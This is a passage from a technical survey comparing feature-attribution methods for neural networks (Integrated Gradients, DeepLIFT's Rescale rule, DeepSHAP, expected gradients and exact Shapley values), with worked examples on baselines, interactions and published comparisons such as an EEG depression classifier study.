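*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* accepts that DeepLIFT violates the axiom and expects "slightly different results" for equivalent networks, but the difference can be large. The network $f - g$ outputs 0 for every input, yet Rescale gives it attributions of (−0.5, 0.5) at (3, 1). These sum to 0, so completeness holds, but both features are dummies and should each get 0. Adding ten copies of $f - g$ to any other network would leave its outputs unchanged and shift its Rescale attributions by (−5, 5). This shows that the difference has no general limit, but not how large it typically is, since training is unlikely to produce branches that cancel exactly.

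### Networks without biases

The two formulas give the same numbers for a ReLU network of any depth if it has no biases and the baseline is zero. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies every activation by the same number, so no unit switches on or off along the path from zero to the input, and the gradient is constant. IG therefore reduces to gradient times input. Every activation on the baseline is zero, so the Rescale multiplier of a ReLU is its output divided by its input, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. These are also the gradients of the ReLU, so Rescale reduces to gradient times input as well.

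Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved the part about Rescale in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Their proof uses layer-wise relevance propagation, an older backward-pass method that gives the same attributions as both Rescale and gradient times input under these conditions.

Most trained networks have biases, and a nonzero baseline has the same effect as adding them. In $f$ and $g$, the constant −1 makes the ReLUs switch on partway along the path.

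### Rescale as a fast version of IG

Ancona and colleagues rewrote several attribution methods as backward passes that differ only in the number they use at each nonlinear unit. Gradient times input uses the unit's gradient at the input, while DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the unit's average gradient between its values at the baseline and at the input. Ancona and colleagues therefore describe DeepLIFT as approximating IG in a single step.

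To find out how well DeepLIFT approximates IG, they tested both methods on networks for handwritten digits, small colour photographs, ImageNet photographs and film reviews. For each input, they set random groups of features to zero, ranging from a single feature to about 80% of them, and measured how well the sum of each group's attributions predicted the change in output. They concluded that IG and DeepLIFT correlate very highly, especially on simple models, and that DeepLIFT is a good and faster substitute for IG.

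This evidence is fairly indirect, because the test compares each method with the network's output, and two methods can predict the output equally well while disagreeing about individual pixels. One result was also predictable. A film-review network had a single hidden layer of 250 ReLUs and one output, so if the explained output was the logit, IG and Rescale had to agree exactly. Gradient times input and switching off one word at a time also matched them, which does not follow from the one-hidden-layer proof. Ancona and colleagues infer that this network was nearly linear, with each word contributing almost independently of the others.

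DeepLIFT's attributions did not agree with IG's on a second film-review network, an LSTM, which reads a text word by word and uses gates that multiply one activation by another. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), both factors and the output rise from 0 to 1. IG gives (3/4, 1/4), which satisfies completeness because it sums to the output change of 1. Their version of DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient for the multiplication and gives (1, 1), which sums to 2. The same doubling can occur in attention layers.

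A special rule for products would restore completeness. If a unit computes $ab$, the multiplier for $a$ can be the average of $b$'s baseline and input values, and vice versa. The attributions in the example then become (1/2, 1/2), which are also the exact Shapley values. They still differ from IG's, because $x_1$ has no effect on the output along the first half of the path.

Sarpong and Commey correctly conclude from the same analysis that Rescale and IG coincide when the input is close enough to the baseline. This agreement isn't specific to Rescale. Any ReLU network is linear close to the baseline, unless the baseline sits exactly where a unit switches, so exact Shapley values and IG coincide there too. But users usually want to explain inputs far from the baseline.

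### How to split an interaction

IG and exact Shapley values can disagree when features interact, whatever the network's depth. No way of splitting an interaction between two features can match both the effect of removing each one alone and the effect of removing them together. For example, take the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1). Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, which suggests attributing 1 to each. But setting both to zero also lowers it by 1, so the attributions should sum to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that for any nonlinear model, the methods they studied must fail to predict the effect of removing at least one group of features.

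IG and exact Shapley do agree on plain products. Feng and colleagues prove this for any number of features and any baseline. With two features, the gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, and its average along the path is halfway between $x'_2$ and $x_2$. IG therefore gives

$$\phi_1 = (x_1 - x'_1)\,\frac{x_2 + x'_2}{2}$$

In the Shapley calculation, $x_1$ adds $(x_1 - x'_1)\,x'_2$ if it joins first and $(x_1 - x'_1)\,x_2$ if it joins second, and the average is the same. With $n$ features, IG's integral breaks up into one term for each set of $k$ other features, with the weight

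$$\int_0^1 \alpha^k (1 - \alpha)^{n-1-k}\,d\alpha = \frac{k!\,(n-1-k)!}{n!}$$

This is the weight in the Shapley formula. Because both formulas are linear in the model, they also agree for regression models that add up single features and products of different features, whatever the coefficients.

It ends when a feature enters a product with a higher power, or when the function has a kink between features. With a baseline of zero:

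| Function | Input | IG | Exact baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $x_1 x_2^2$ | (1, 1) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (3/2, 1/2) |

For $x_1 x_2^2$, the gradients at a point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the path are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$, and their averages along the path are 1/3 and 2/3. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that IG divides any product of powers in proportion to the exponents, as it did for $x_1^{100}\,x_2$ earlier.

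The same work defends IG's split as more equitable because the equal split ignores how the function combines its features. Near (1, 1), a 1% increase in $x_2$ raises the output by about 2%, compared with 1% for the same increase in $x_1$. The argument for the equal split, given earlier, is that the output is zero if either feature is missing.

Which argument is better depends on whether intermediate values of the features mean anything. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are yes-or-no features coded as 0 or 1, such as whether a patient smokes, then $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1 x_2^2$ are equal for every possible patient. IG still divides credit between the features differently for the two functions, because it uses gradients at intermediate values such as 0.4, which no patient can have. The Shapley value uses only the possible combinations. For blood pressure or income, intermediate values are real, so the Shapley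 value loses information about the model by ignoring the function's shape there.

For the minimum at (2, 1), IG and Rescale attribute the whole output to the smaller feature, giving (0, 1), while exact Shapley and RevealCancel split it equally, giving (0.5, 0.5). The methods differed in the same way in the earlier example at (1, 3). Rescale has to match IG here because the network $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ has one hidden layer plus a direct connection.

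Shrikumar and colleagues call the (0, 1) answer misleading because $x_2$ affects the ReLU only when $x_1$ is present, and $x_1$'s attribution of zero hides that dependence. A defender of IG can reply that $x_2$ is the bottleneck, so increasing $x_1$ would not increase the output.

A different axiom supports each answer. Besides the axioms that the two methods share, *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists proportionality for IG and demand monotonicity for exact baseline Shapley. Sundararajan and Najmi define demand monotonicity to mean that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its attribution.

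IG violates demand monotonicity on $\min(x_1, x_2)$. If $x_2$ stays at 1 and $x_1$ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the output rises from 0.9 to 1, but IG's attribution to $x_1$ drops from 0.9 to 0 because $x_2$ is now the smaller feature. The Shapley attribution to $x_1$ rises from 0.45 to 0.5. Rescale matches IG on this network, so DeepSHAP also violates demand monotonicity, the axiom that best distinguishes the Shapley values it approximates from IG. This seems a serious defect for someone who compares applicants, because an applicant with a higher income could get a better score from a lender's model while the attribution to income falls to zero.

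### Exact Shapley and IG on tabular data

Feng and colleagues compared IG with exact baseline Shapley on simulated tabular data, but did not test DeepSHAP. In each simulation, they generated 10,000 examples from a known formula, with feature values between −1 and 2 and some random noise, and trained a ReLU network on them. They explained 100 random examples relative to a baseline of 0.5 for every feature, the middle of the range.

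The first formula was additive, with five features:

$$\max(0, x_1) + x_2^3 + e^{-2x_3} + \frac{1}{1 + |x_4|} + \sqrt{|x_5|}$$

IG and exact Shapley values agree perfectly on the formula itself because it is additive, so any difference on the trained network comes from interactions the network introduced while fitting the data. The researchers found such differences for all five features, smallest for $x_4$, and judged them not substantial.

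The second formula had eight features and several kinds of interaction. It added the following terms to the plain sum of the features:

$$1.5\,|x_7 + x_8| + 2\max(x_5, x_6) + 0.5\,x_3 x_4^2 + x_1 x_2$$

On the formula, the two methods agree for $x_1$ and $x_2$ but not for the other features. Fitting a ReLU network to the formula added little disagreement. Small differences appeared for $x_1$ too, and those for the other features were not substantially larger than on the formula. The researchers conclude that the differences are "not excessively big" and that the choice between methods can be based on convenience. They prefer exact Shapley because, unlike IG, it also works for decision trees.

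The central baseline helps to explain why the differences were modest. For $x_1 x_2^2$, subtracting their formula for IG from their formula for exact Shapley gives a gap in the attribution to $x_1$ of

$$\frac{(x_1 - x'_1)(x_2 - x'_2)^2}{6}$$

The gap between the methods grows with the cube of the distance from the baseline. In the simulation, no feature was more than 1.5 from its baseline, so the methods could differ by at most 0.28 on the term $0.5\,x_3 x_4^2$. With a baseline at the bottom of the range, the distance could reach 3 and the gap 2.25, eight times as large.

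The two methods can differ widely on the maximum, even with the central baseline. Suppose $x_5 = 2$ and $x_6 = 1.9$, so that the term $2\max(x_5, x_6)$ is 3 above its baseline value. IG attributes all 3 to $x_5$, while exact Shapley attributes 1.6 to $x_5$ and 1.4 to $x_6$. The choice of method would therefore matter to a bank that had to tell a customer which of two nearly equal factors drove a decision. The paper's formula for IG on the maximum is wrong. It credits $x_1$ whenever $x_1 + x_2$ is positive, which is the condition for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. The correct condition for the maximum is that $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$.

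With eight features, exact Shapley values require only 256 network outputs per baseline, so a bank with a table of this size can compute them directly, without DeepSHAP.

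## How much of the disagreement comes from the baseline

The previous section compared IG and DeepSHAP using the same baselines, but researchers often use different ones. They usually run IG with one baseline, such as a black image, and DeepSHAP with a background set of training examples. Comparing the two then changes both the formula and the baseline, as in a 2026 study of networks that classify EEG recordings.

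The two-input network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ shows how much the choice of baseline can change the attributions. It has one hidden layer, so IG and DeepSHAP agree exactly whenever they use the same baselines. For the input (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), both give (4/3, 2/3). A second baseline, (2, 0), differs from the input only in $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets the whole rise in output from 1 to 2, and the attributions are (0, 1). Averaging over the two baselines gives (2/3, 5/6), which puts $x_2$ ahead of $x_1$.

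| Baselines | IG and DeepSHAP | Exact Shapley | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4/3, 2/3) | (3/2, 1/2) | 2 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Average over both | (2/3, 5/6) | (3/4, 3/4) | 3/2 |
| Mean baseline (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |

IG with the zero baseline and DeepSHAP with both baselines rank the features in opposite orders (a rank correlation of −1), although the two formulas give the same attributions for each baseline. Switching from the zero baseline to both baselines lowers the attribution to $x_1$ by at least 2/3, while switching from IG to exact Shapley values changes it by at most 1/6.

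The last row of the table uses the mean of the two baselines as a single baseline, as the 2017 version of DeepSHAP did. The features now receive equal attributions, which sum to 2 instead of 3/2 because the network outputs 0 at the mean baseline but 0.5 on average over the two original baselines. Chen and colleagues point out that using the mean baseline is equivalent to averaging attributions only for linear models, and argue that averaging is the correct procedure for other models. Shrikumar and colleagues had earlier suggested averaging over several baselines as a rule of thumb, alongside choosing one sensible baseline.

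### Expected gradients

The fair counterpart to DeepSHAP with a background set is expected gradients, the averaged form of IG that GradientExplainer computes. Sarpong and Commey credit the method to Erion and colleagues. For a background set $D$, its formula is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

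The expectation is over two random choices, a baseline $b$ from the background set $D$ and a position $\alpha$ on the straight line from that baseline to the input. Each draw contributes the gradient at that point times the feature's change from baseline to input. The average satisfies completeness relative to the background set, so the attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output over $D$, the same total as for DeepSHAP.

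Expected gradients has some error with any finite number of draws. In the two-input example, a draw with baseline (2, 0) gives (0, 1). A draw with baseline (0, 0) gives (0, 0) if its point is on the first third of the line, where the ReLU is off, and (2, 1) otherwise. These average to the correct (2/3, 5/6), but individual draws are far from it. $x_1$ gets a larger attribution than $x_2$ in about one run in six with 20 draws, and in about 3% of runs with 100. DeepSHAP has no such error here, because it needs only one backward pass for each of the two baselines. Part of a measured disagreement between expected gradients and DeepSHAP can therefore be sampling noise. Running IG in full from every baseline removes the noise but takes much more computation.

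### Dark pixels

Both methods multiply by $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black baseline they give a black pixel exactly zero attribution, however much the network relies on it, and they tend to give dark pixels little.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a convolutional network that reached 75.56% accuracy and chose three photographs of black objects: a plane, a horse and an ostrich. They ran DeepSHAP twice on each photograph to explain the probability of the correct class, first with a single black baseline and then with 1,000 random training images as baselines. They then grouped the pixels into ten bands of brightness and added up the absolute attributions in each band.

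Dark pixels were common in the photographs, but they received little of the total attribution with the black baseline and a large share with the training images. The researchers report that IG and a sampling estimate of the Shapley value show the same bias. Someone who compared IG using a black baseline with DeepSHAP using training images would therefore find that only DeepSHAP highlights the black horse, and might wrongly conclude that the formula caused the difference.

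The evidence is three photographs and a judgement that the black pixels should matter, but the arithmetic leaves little doubt about the cause. The arithmetic also suggests that a background set has its own bias. In a linear model, averaging over a background set gives the same attributions as using its mean as the baseline, so a pixel of exactly average brightness gets zero. In a nonlinear network, the contributions relative to brighter and darker baselines need not cancel, so the effect should be weaker.

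A similar effect occurs in empty parts of an image. In the experiment with handwritten zeros described earlier, DeepSHAP assigned credit to the empty centre of the digit. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the background set, since a blank baseline would have matched the centre and given it no credit.

### Matched baselines in small regression networks

When researchers do match the baselines, the two methods can agree closely. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network on simulated climate data to estimate the average temperature of the globe, with natural year-to-year fluctuations removed, from a map of one year's temperatures. They then explained its estimate of 15.4°C for a simulated 2022, using IG and DeepSHAP with the same four baselines:

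| Baseline map | Network's output for the baseline | Amount to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C |

The two methods produced almost identical heatmaps when they used the same baseline, but the heatmaps differed greatly from one baseline to another. The Himalayas mattered a lot in explaining why 2022 was warmer than 1850–1880, but not why it was warmer than 0°C. Many parts of the deep tropics mattered only for the comparison with 0°C. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore warn against comparing methods that use different baselines, because a reader may mistake the effect of the baseline for a difference between the methods.

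They suggest that the methods agreed because the network was simple and the task nearly linear, which seems right. The network had two hidden layers, so the proof of exact agreement for one hidden layer doesn't cover it, but those layers contained only 13 ReLUs. The methods can differ only if some of these switch on or off between the baseline and the input, and probably few do between two realistic temperature maps. They also compared the methods' pictures for only one year and didn't report how strongly the two correlated.

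A second study replaces DeepSHAP with exact Shapley values. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network on Lorenz-63, a set of three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. The network has three hidden layers, with 128, 64 and 64 ReLUs, and predicts the variables $x$, $y$ and $z$ a short time ahead. Because it has only three inputs, exact Shapley values can be computed from eight combinations of features.

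IG and exact Shapley gave similar answers when the baseline was the average state of the system. Both ranked $y$ as the most important input overall and gave much less credit to $x$ and $z$. The researchers also correlated the signed attributions of several methods over 500 states. IG and exact Shapley fell into one group, along with a reference that applies IG's formula directly to the Lorenz equations instead of to the network. Higgs and colleagues caution that the two methods are still not interchangeable.

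This agreement is less surprising because the rates of change in Lorenz-63 contain only single variables and the products $xy$ and $xz$, for which IG and exact Shapley always agree. Higher powers build up over the forecast period, however, and the two methods can then disagree.

Both studies concern regression, and the larger network has 256 hidden units. Image classifiers have far more layers at which the Rescale rule can depart from IG, so these results can't establish how much of the disagreement in classifiers comes from the baseline.

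### Matched baselines in image classifiers

Zhuo and Ge (2024) provide more relevant figures in *IG²*, a paper written mainly to promote their own variant of IG. They compared it with several existing methods, including IG with a black baseline, expected gradients and DeepSHAP. Expected gradients and DeepSHAP drew their baselines from the same distribution, which for ImageNet photographs consisted of images from classes other than the one being explained.

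Their first score, which Kapishnikov and colleagues also used, measures how well the attributions match human annotators' outlines. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen pixel inside the outline has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen pixel outside it. Two further scores use the network. One measures how quickly the probability of the class rises as pixels are added to an uninformative background, starting with the highest attributions. The other measures how quickly that probability falls as pixels are deleted in the same order, with a faster fall giving a lower and therefore better score.

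| Test | IG, black baseline | Expected gradients | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, match with outlines | 0.536 | 0.666 | 0.694 |
| ImageNet, adding pixels | 0.476 | 0.557 | 0.543 |
| ImageNet, deleting pixels (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.206 |
| Wafer maps, match with outlines | 0.732 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| Faces, match with outlines | 0.705 | 0.698 | 0.699 |

On the ImageNet outlines, IG with a black baseline scored 0.158 below DeepSHAP. Sampled baselines closed about four fifths of that gap, leaving 0.028. On the wafer maps, which show defective chips on discs of silicon, sampled baselines of wafers without a failure pattern closed nine tenths of the gap. On the faces, there was hardly any gap to close. The baselines for each facial attribute, such as black hair, were faces that differed from the explained face in that attribute and resembled it in the others.

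These fractions are rough because Zhuo and Ge did not run DeepSHAP with a black baseline. If that baseline had lowered DeepSHAP's score by a different amount than it lowered IG's, the split between baseline and formula would depend on which was changed first. The outlines are also a poor test of which method is right, as the edge detector's good score in the Guided IG experiments showed. They are used here only to measure how much the results change with the baseline.

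IG with a black baseline and DeepSHAP had almost the same deletion score, 0.205 and 0.206. Expected gradients, which matches IG's baselines to DeepSHAP's, scored 0.116, so matching the baselines created a large difference. Yet Zhuo and Ge describe the ImageNet heatmaps from expected gradients and DeepSHAP as similar. Deleting the top-ranked pixels can therefore give quite different results even when the heatmaps look alike. Some of the disagreement on a deep classifier remains after the baselines match, and equal scores don't mean that two methods highlight the same pixels.

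Zhuo and Ge also ran a test on synthetic data small enough for them to compute reference Shapley values. Switching from a zero baseline to sampled baselines raised IG's correlation with these values from 0.714 to 0.814, close to DeepSHAP's 0.821. It also raised IG's score on a measure of how well the attributions matched each feature's approximate effect on the output, from 0.349 to 0.596, but this moved IG further from DeepSHAP, which scored 0.380.

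### Which baseline is right?

Using the same baseline for both methods requires choosing one, and researchers disagree about what it should represent. Some want a neutral input that contains no information, others want typical data, and others want an example from a contrasting class.

Mamalakis and colleagues support a single neutral baseline for classifiers, even though they used four baselines for their climate network. They argue that in a regression, the baseline determines what a prediction such as 15.4°C is compared with. In a classifier, they say, the other classes already provide the comparison, so the baseline should not add another. But the classes provide only alternative outputs, and an attribution also requires an alternative value for every pixel. A black image and a grey image are both neutral, but they can produce different attributions for the same class.

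Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue for a black baseline. They say that people describe an image by comparison with a black one, in which every pixel value is zero, just as people measure a car's speed against the stationary road. They acknowledge that an object-detection network still outputs boxes and class scores when its input is black, so they fix the baseline input at black and treat whatever the network outputs for it as the baseline output. This makes the calculation well defined, but black pixels in the image, such as those of a black horse, still receive no attribution because they match the baseline.

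In *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) object to using any single baseline because several inputs may have an output of zero, and choosing one of them could bias the attributions. Their example is the function $x^3 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6$, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. This example doesn't show the bias, because the function has only one feature and completeness gives it the same attribution from all three baselines. The problem does arise with two features. The two-input network outputs 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 0), but IG gives (4/3, 2/3) relative to the first and (1, 1) relative to the second.

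As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose a set of baselines that mix the input with a default image, patch by patch, as the Shapley calculation does. Their method averages IG over these baselines to approximate the relative sizes of Shapley values. On the two-input network, it uses (0, 0) half the time and (2, 0) and (0, 1) a quarter of the time each. The resulting attributions are (7/6, 7/12), a ratio of two to one. IG gives the same ratio with the zero baseline alone, and the exact Shapley ratio is three to one, so the extra baselines bring IG no closer to Shapley in this case.

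Martino and Tschiatschek instead define neutrality by the network's output, changing the input until the network gives every class about the same probability. This avoids deciding whether black or grey means "nothing", but it doesn't identify a unique baseline, because many images can produce equal probabilities. The method reaches one that depends on its route from the input. The procedure can also target a prediction that favours one alternative class, or a tie between two classes, and the baseline then represents a contrast between classes.

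The argument for typical data is that every baseline is realistic and the result is easy to interpret, because it shows what distinguishes this input from the population. Chen and colleagues call the training set a natural choice, and their survey of older men showed how a narrower population changes the question. For images, Zhuo and Ge object that random training examples bear no relation to the image being explained. They show this with handwritten 1s placed at different positions in the frame, using 7s as baselines. A 1 lacks the bar at the top left of a 7, so the important area should move with the digit. But the sampled 7s stay in place, and the expected-gradients heatmaps do not follow the missing bar.

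DeepSHAP uses the same pixel-by-pixel differences, so it should have the same difficulty. On ImageNet, Zhuo and Ge found that both methods highlighted irrelevant objects, such as a dog in a picture labelled "basketball".

Zhuo and Ge conclude that a baseline should meet three conditions: the network assigns it to another class, it looks like real data, and it is related to the input. A black image meets none of them, and a random image from another class meets only the first two. To meet all three, they start from the input and change it step by step until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of an example from another class.

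They tested this constructed baseline on the wafer maps while keeping IG's straight path. The match with the outlines was 0.732 for a black baseline, 0.810 for training data and 0.845 for the constructed baseline. In the test that adds pixels, training data scored lowest at 0.777, the black baseline scored 0.829, and the constructed baseline again scored highest at 0.842.

The constructed baseline has two weaknesses. It may be unrealistic, because the procedure that produces it closely resembles the one used for adversarial attacks, which change an image to fool a network. The result also depends on which class supplies the contrast. For ImageNet photographs that contained distracting objects, Zhuo and Ge's full method matched the outlines better with closely related classes (0.905) than with unrelated ones (0.864). For photographs with a plain background, it did better with unrelated classes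 (0.781) than with closely related ones (0.755).

No experiment on a network can settle this dispute, because the three kinds of baseline correspond to different questions. A doctor who wants to know why a scan suggests one disease and not another needs a contrasting class, while an epidemiologist may want a comparison with the general population. Sarpong and Commey therefore count dependence on the baseline as a failure only if researchers don't state which baseline they used, or present their attributions as the only correct ones. This standard is a little lenient on neutral baselines. Black, grey and blurred images are all used to answer the same question, how the input compares with "no information", so if they produce different attributions, stating which one was used doesn't make the choice less arbitrary.

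### Checking that a comparison is fair

In the same survey, published in July 2026, Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure for investigating disagreement between two methods:

1. Check that both explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and their definitions of an absent feature.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
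4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three checks find no mismatch.

For IG and DeepSHAP, the first check means using the same output in both runs, either the logit or the probability of the same class, and comparing pixels with pixels rather than with patches. If the comparison uses heatmaps, both must also treat signs and colour channels the same way. The second check means giving both methods the same list of baselines, because drawing a separate sample from the training set for each method adds noise. Sarpong and Commey also ask researchers to report the baseline, or the distribution it came from and the number of samples.

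The third check works differently for the two methods. More steps or more draws bring IG and expected gradients closer to their exact values. More baselines make DeepSHAP's average more stable but don't remove the error in the Rescale rule, which is part of the formula under comparison. For DeepSHAP, one can check completeness instead.

Sarpong and Commey also state a stricter principle: a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a definition of absence, a baseline, a path and a way of altering inputs. IG and DeepSHAP can't fully meet this standard, because IG follows a straight path through the inputs while DeepSHAP doesn't use a path. It makes sense to hold everything else constant, so that any remaining disagreement comes from the formulas.

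Completeness also offers a quick test of published results. If two complete methods explain the same output with the same baselines, their attributions must add up to the same total. In the two-input example, IG with the zero baseline sums to 2 and DeepSHAP with both baselines sums to 1.5, which shows that the baselines differ. Equal totals are weaker evidence that the baselines match, since (0, 0) and (1, 0) both give a total of 2 but divide it differently. A researcher with access to the network can run both methods with both choices of baseline. The four results separate the effect of the baseline from that of the formula, which Zhuo and Ge's three columns do only partly.

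## Contrast, spatial spread and feature rankings in published comparisons

In published comparisons, researchers often run each method with its customary baseline and then describe the results in terms of contrast, spread and agreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% reported running into conflicts between explanation methods in their daily work.

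In these comparisons, "contrast" can mean a difference between classes, as when a brain region receives more attribution in patients than in healthy people. It can also mean a difference between strong and weak features within a single explanation. "Spread" can mean that features receive nearly equal attribution, or that a heatmap highlights a large area.

These properties vary independently. If a method attributes (4, 3, 2, 1) to four sensors for both patients and healthy people, its attributions vary widely across sensors but are the same for both classes. A method that gives (3, 2, 3, 2) for patients and (2, 3, 2, 3) for healthy people separates the classes, although its attributions are much more even. Attribution values alone don't determine the area of a heatmap either, because ten bright pixels can form one small spot or be scattered across the picture.

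### Measuring evenness and agreement

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income, and it works equally well for attributions. Sort the absolute attributions from smallest to largest, $v_1 \le \dots \le v_n$. Then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\,v_i}{n \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all features have the same attribution, and it approaches 1 if one feature out of many has all the attribution. A higher value means that fewer features hold most of the attribution. For example, the attributions (4, 3, 2, 1) have a coefficient of 0.25, and (3, 2, 3, 2) have a coefficient of 0.1. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applies the coefficient to both IG and DeepSHAP attributions.

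The Gini coefficient depends heavily on whether one averages attributions across inputs before computing it. If one input has attributions (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), each has a coefficient of 0.5, the maximum for two features, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a coefficient of 0. Attributions can therefore be evenly spread on average although the explanations of single inputs are very concentrated.

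Kendall's tau compares two rankings by looking at every pair of features. If the two methods put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, and it is usually higher than tau. For the rankings A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs are in the same order, so tau is 0.67, while rho is 0.8.

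Some studies count how many of the top $k$ features two methods share, so their results depend on $k$. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, tested six methods on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At a fixed $k$, the pairs that included IG were among those that agreed least. When the researchers let $k$ vary with the number of peaks in each method's attributions, IG agreed more with the other methods. IG had 7.3 peaks per sentence on average and SHAP had 4.5, so a fixed $k$ cut off more of IG's peaks. But this study used Partition SHAP, which runs the network on altered inputs, so the figures don't apply to DeepSHAP.

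### A deep network for EEG recordings

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, compared DeepSHAP with IG on a network that detects major depression from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. The 19-channel recordings came from 140 adults, half with moderate to severe depression and half healthy. They cut the first five minutes of each recording into two-second segments of 400 time points per channel and used these to train InceptionTime, a convolutional network with six blocks of filters of different lengths. The network was right 91% of the time on people whose recordings it had not seen in training.

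An explanation of one segment has 7,600 attributions, one for each channel and time point. Šarčević and Frid averaged the absolute values of these attributions over time, then within each person, and then over the five networks trained on different splits of the data. This left 19 numbers per method, one for each channel, which they also plotted separately for patients and healthy people.

The researchers describe IG's patterns as "broadly consistent" with DeepSHAP's, with "somewhat stronger contrast between the two classes". Both methods gave high attributions to four electrodes on the right side of the head: F4 at the front, T4 and T6 at the side, and O2 at the back. With DeepSHAP, T4 was high in both groups. The researchers judged the class contrast from bar charts and scalp maps and did not quantify it.

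IG and DeepSHAP rank the channels much less similarly than this description suggests. Šarčević and Frid also ran three other methods. Grad-CAM highlights the stretches of time to which a late convolutional layer responds. Occlusion replaces short stretches of one channel with zeros and measures how far the predicted probability falls. Permutation importance measures the same fall after swapping a whole channel between segments. Kendall's tau between the channel rankings was 0.93 for IG and Grad-CAM, 0.89 for IG and permutation importance, and 0.87 for Grad-CAM and permutation importance. It was only 0.36 to 0.44 between DeepSHAP and the other methods.

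The 19 channels form 171 pairs. A tau of 0.93 means that IG and Grad-CAM order only 6 of these pairs differently, while a tau of 0.36 to 0.44 means that two rankings differ on 48 to 55. Even the lower values are above what chance would give, since tau for two random orders of the channels typically lies within 0.17 of zero.

A low tau is compatible with the description "broadly consistent". Suppose two methods picked the same top four channels but otherwise ranked the channels at random. They would agree on the order of all 60 pairs made up of a top channel and one of the other 15. They would also agree on about half of the remaining 111 pairs, giving a tau of about 0.35. DeepSHAP and IG may therefore agree on which few channels matter most but agree on little else.

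Part of the 0.93 agreement arises because both sets of scores multiply gradients by the input. Grad-CAM ranks moments in time but cannot rank channels, because the convolutions have already mixed them by the layer at which it operates. Šarčević and Frid therefore added gradient times input to obtain channel-level scores. IG with a zero baseline also multiplies its gradients by the input.

The Gini coefficients were:

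| Method | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.234 |
| IG | 0.226 |
| Grad-CAM with gradient times input | 0.218 |
| Permutation | 0.216 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.185 |

DeepSHAP's attribution distribution has the lowest Gini coefficient of the five, so it is the most even. The paper incorrectly describes this value as a sign of "a more concentrated attribution distribution". All five distributions are fairly even. As a fraction of the mean, the average gap between two channels is roughly twice the Gini coefficient, or 45% for IG and 37% for DeepSHAP.

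An equal amount of noise in every channel would be enough to produce the difference, because taking absolute values makes the noise positive and so raises every channel's attribution. Adding 22% of IG's mean attribution to each of the 19 channels would lower IG's coefficient from 0.226 to 0.185. But it would not change the order of the channels, so it can't explain the low tau, although small gaps between channels make the order easier to disturb.

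### What the EEG comparison leaves open

Šarčević and Frid gave the two methods different baselines and different segments to explain. DeepSHAP's baseline was 40 random training segments for each network, while IG's was either a flat signal of zeros or random noise with the mean and variance of the training data. The 4,000 segments explained with DeepSHAP came from the test data in general, while the 4,000 explained with IG were "true positives". This presumably means segments that the network classified correctly, because the paper also shows IG's results for healthy people.

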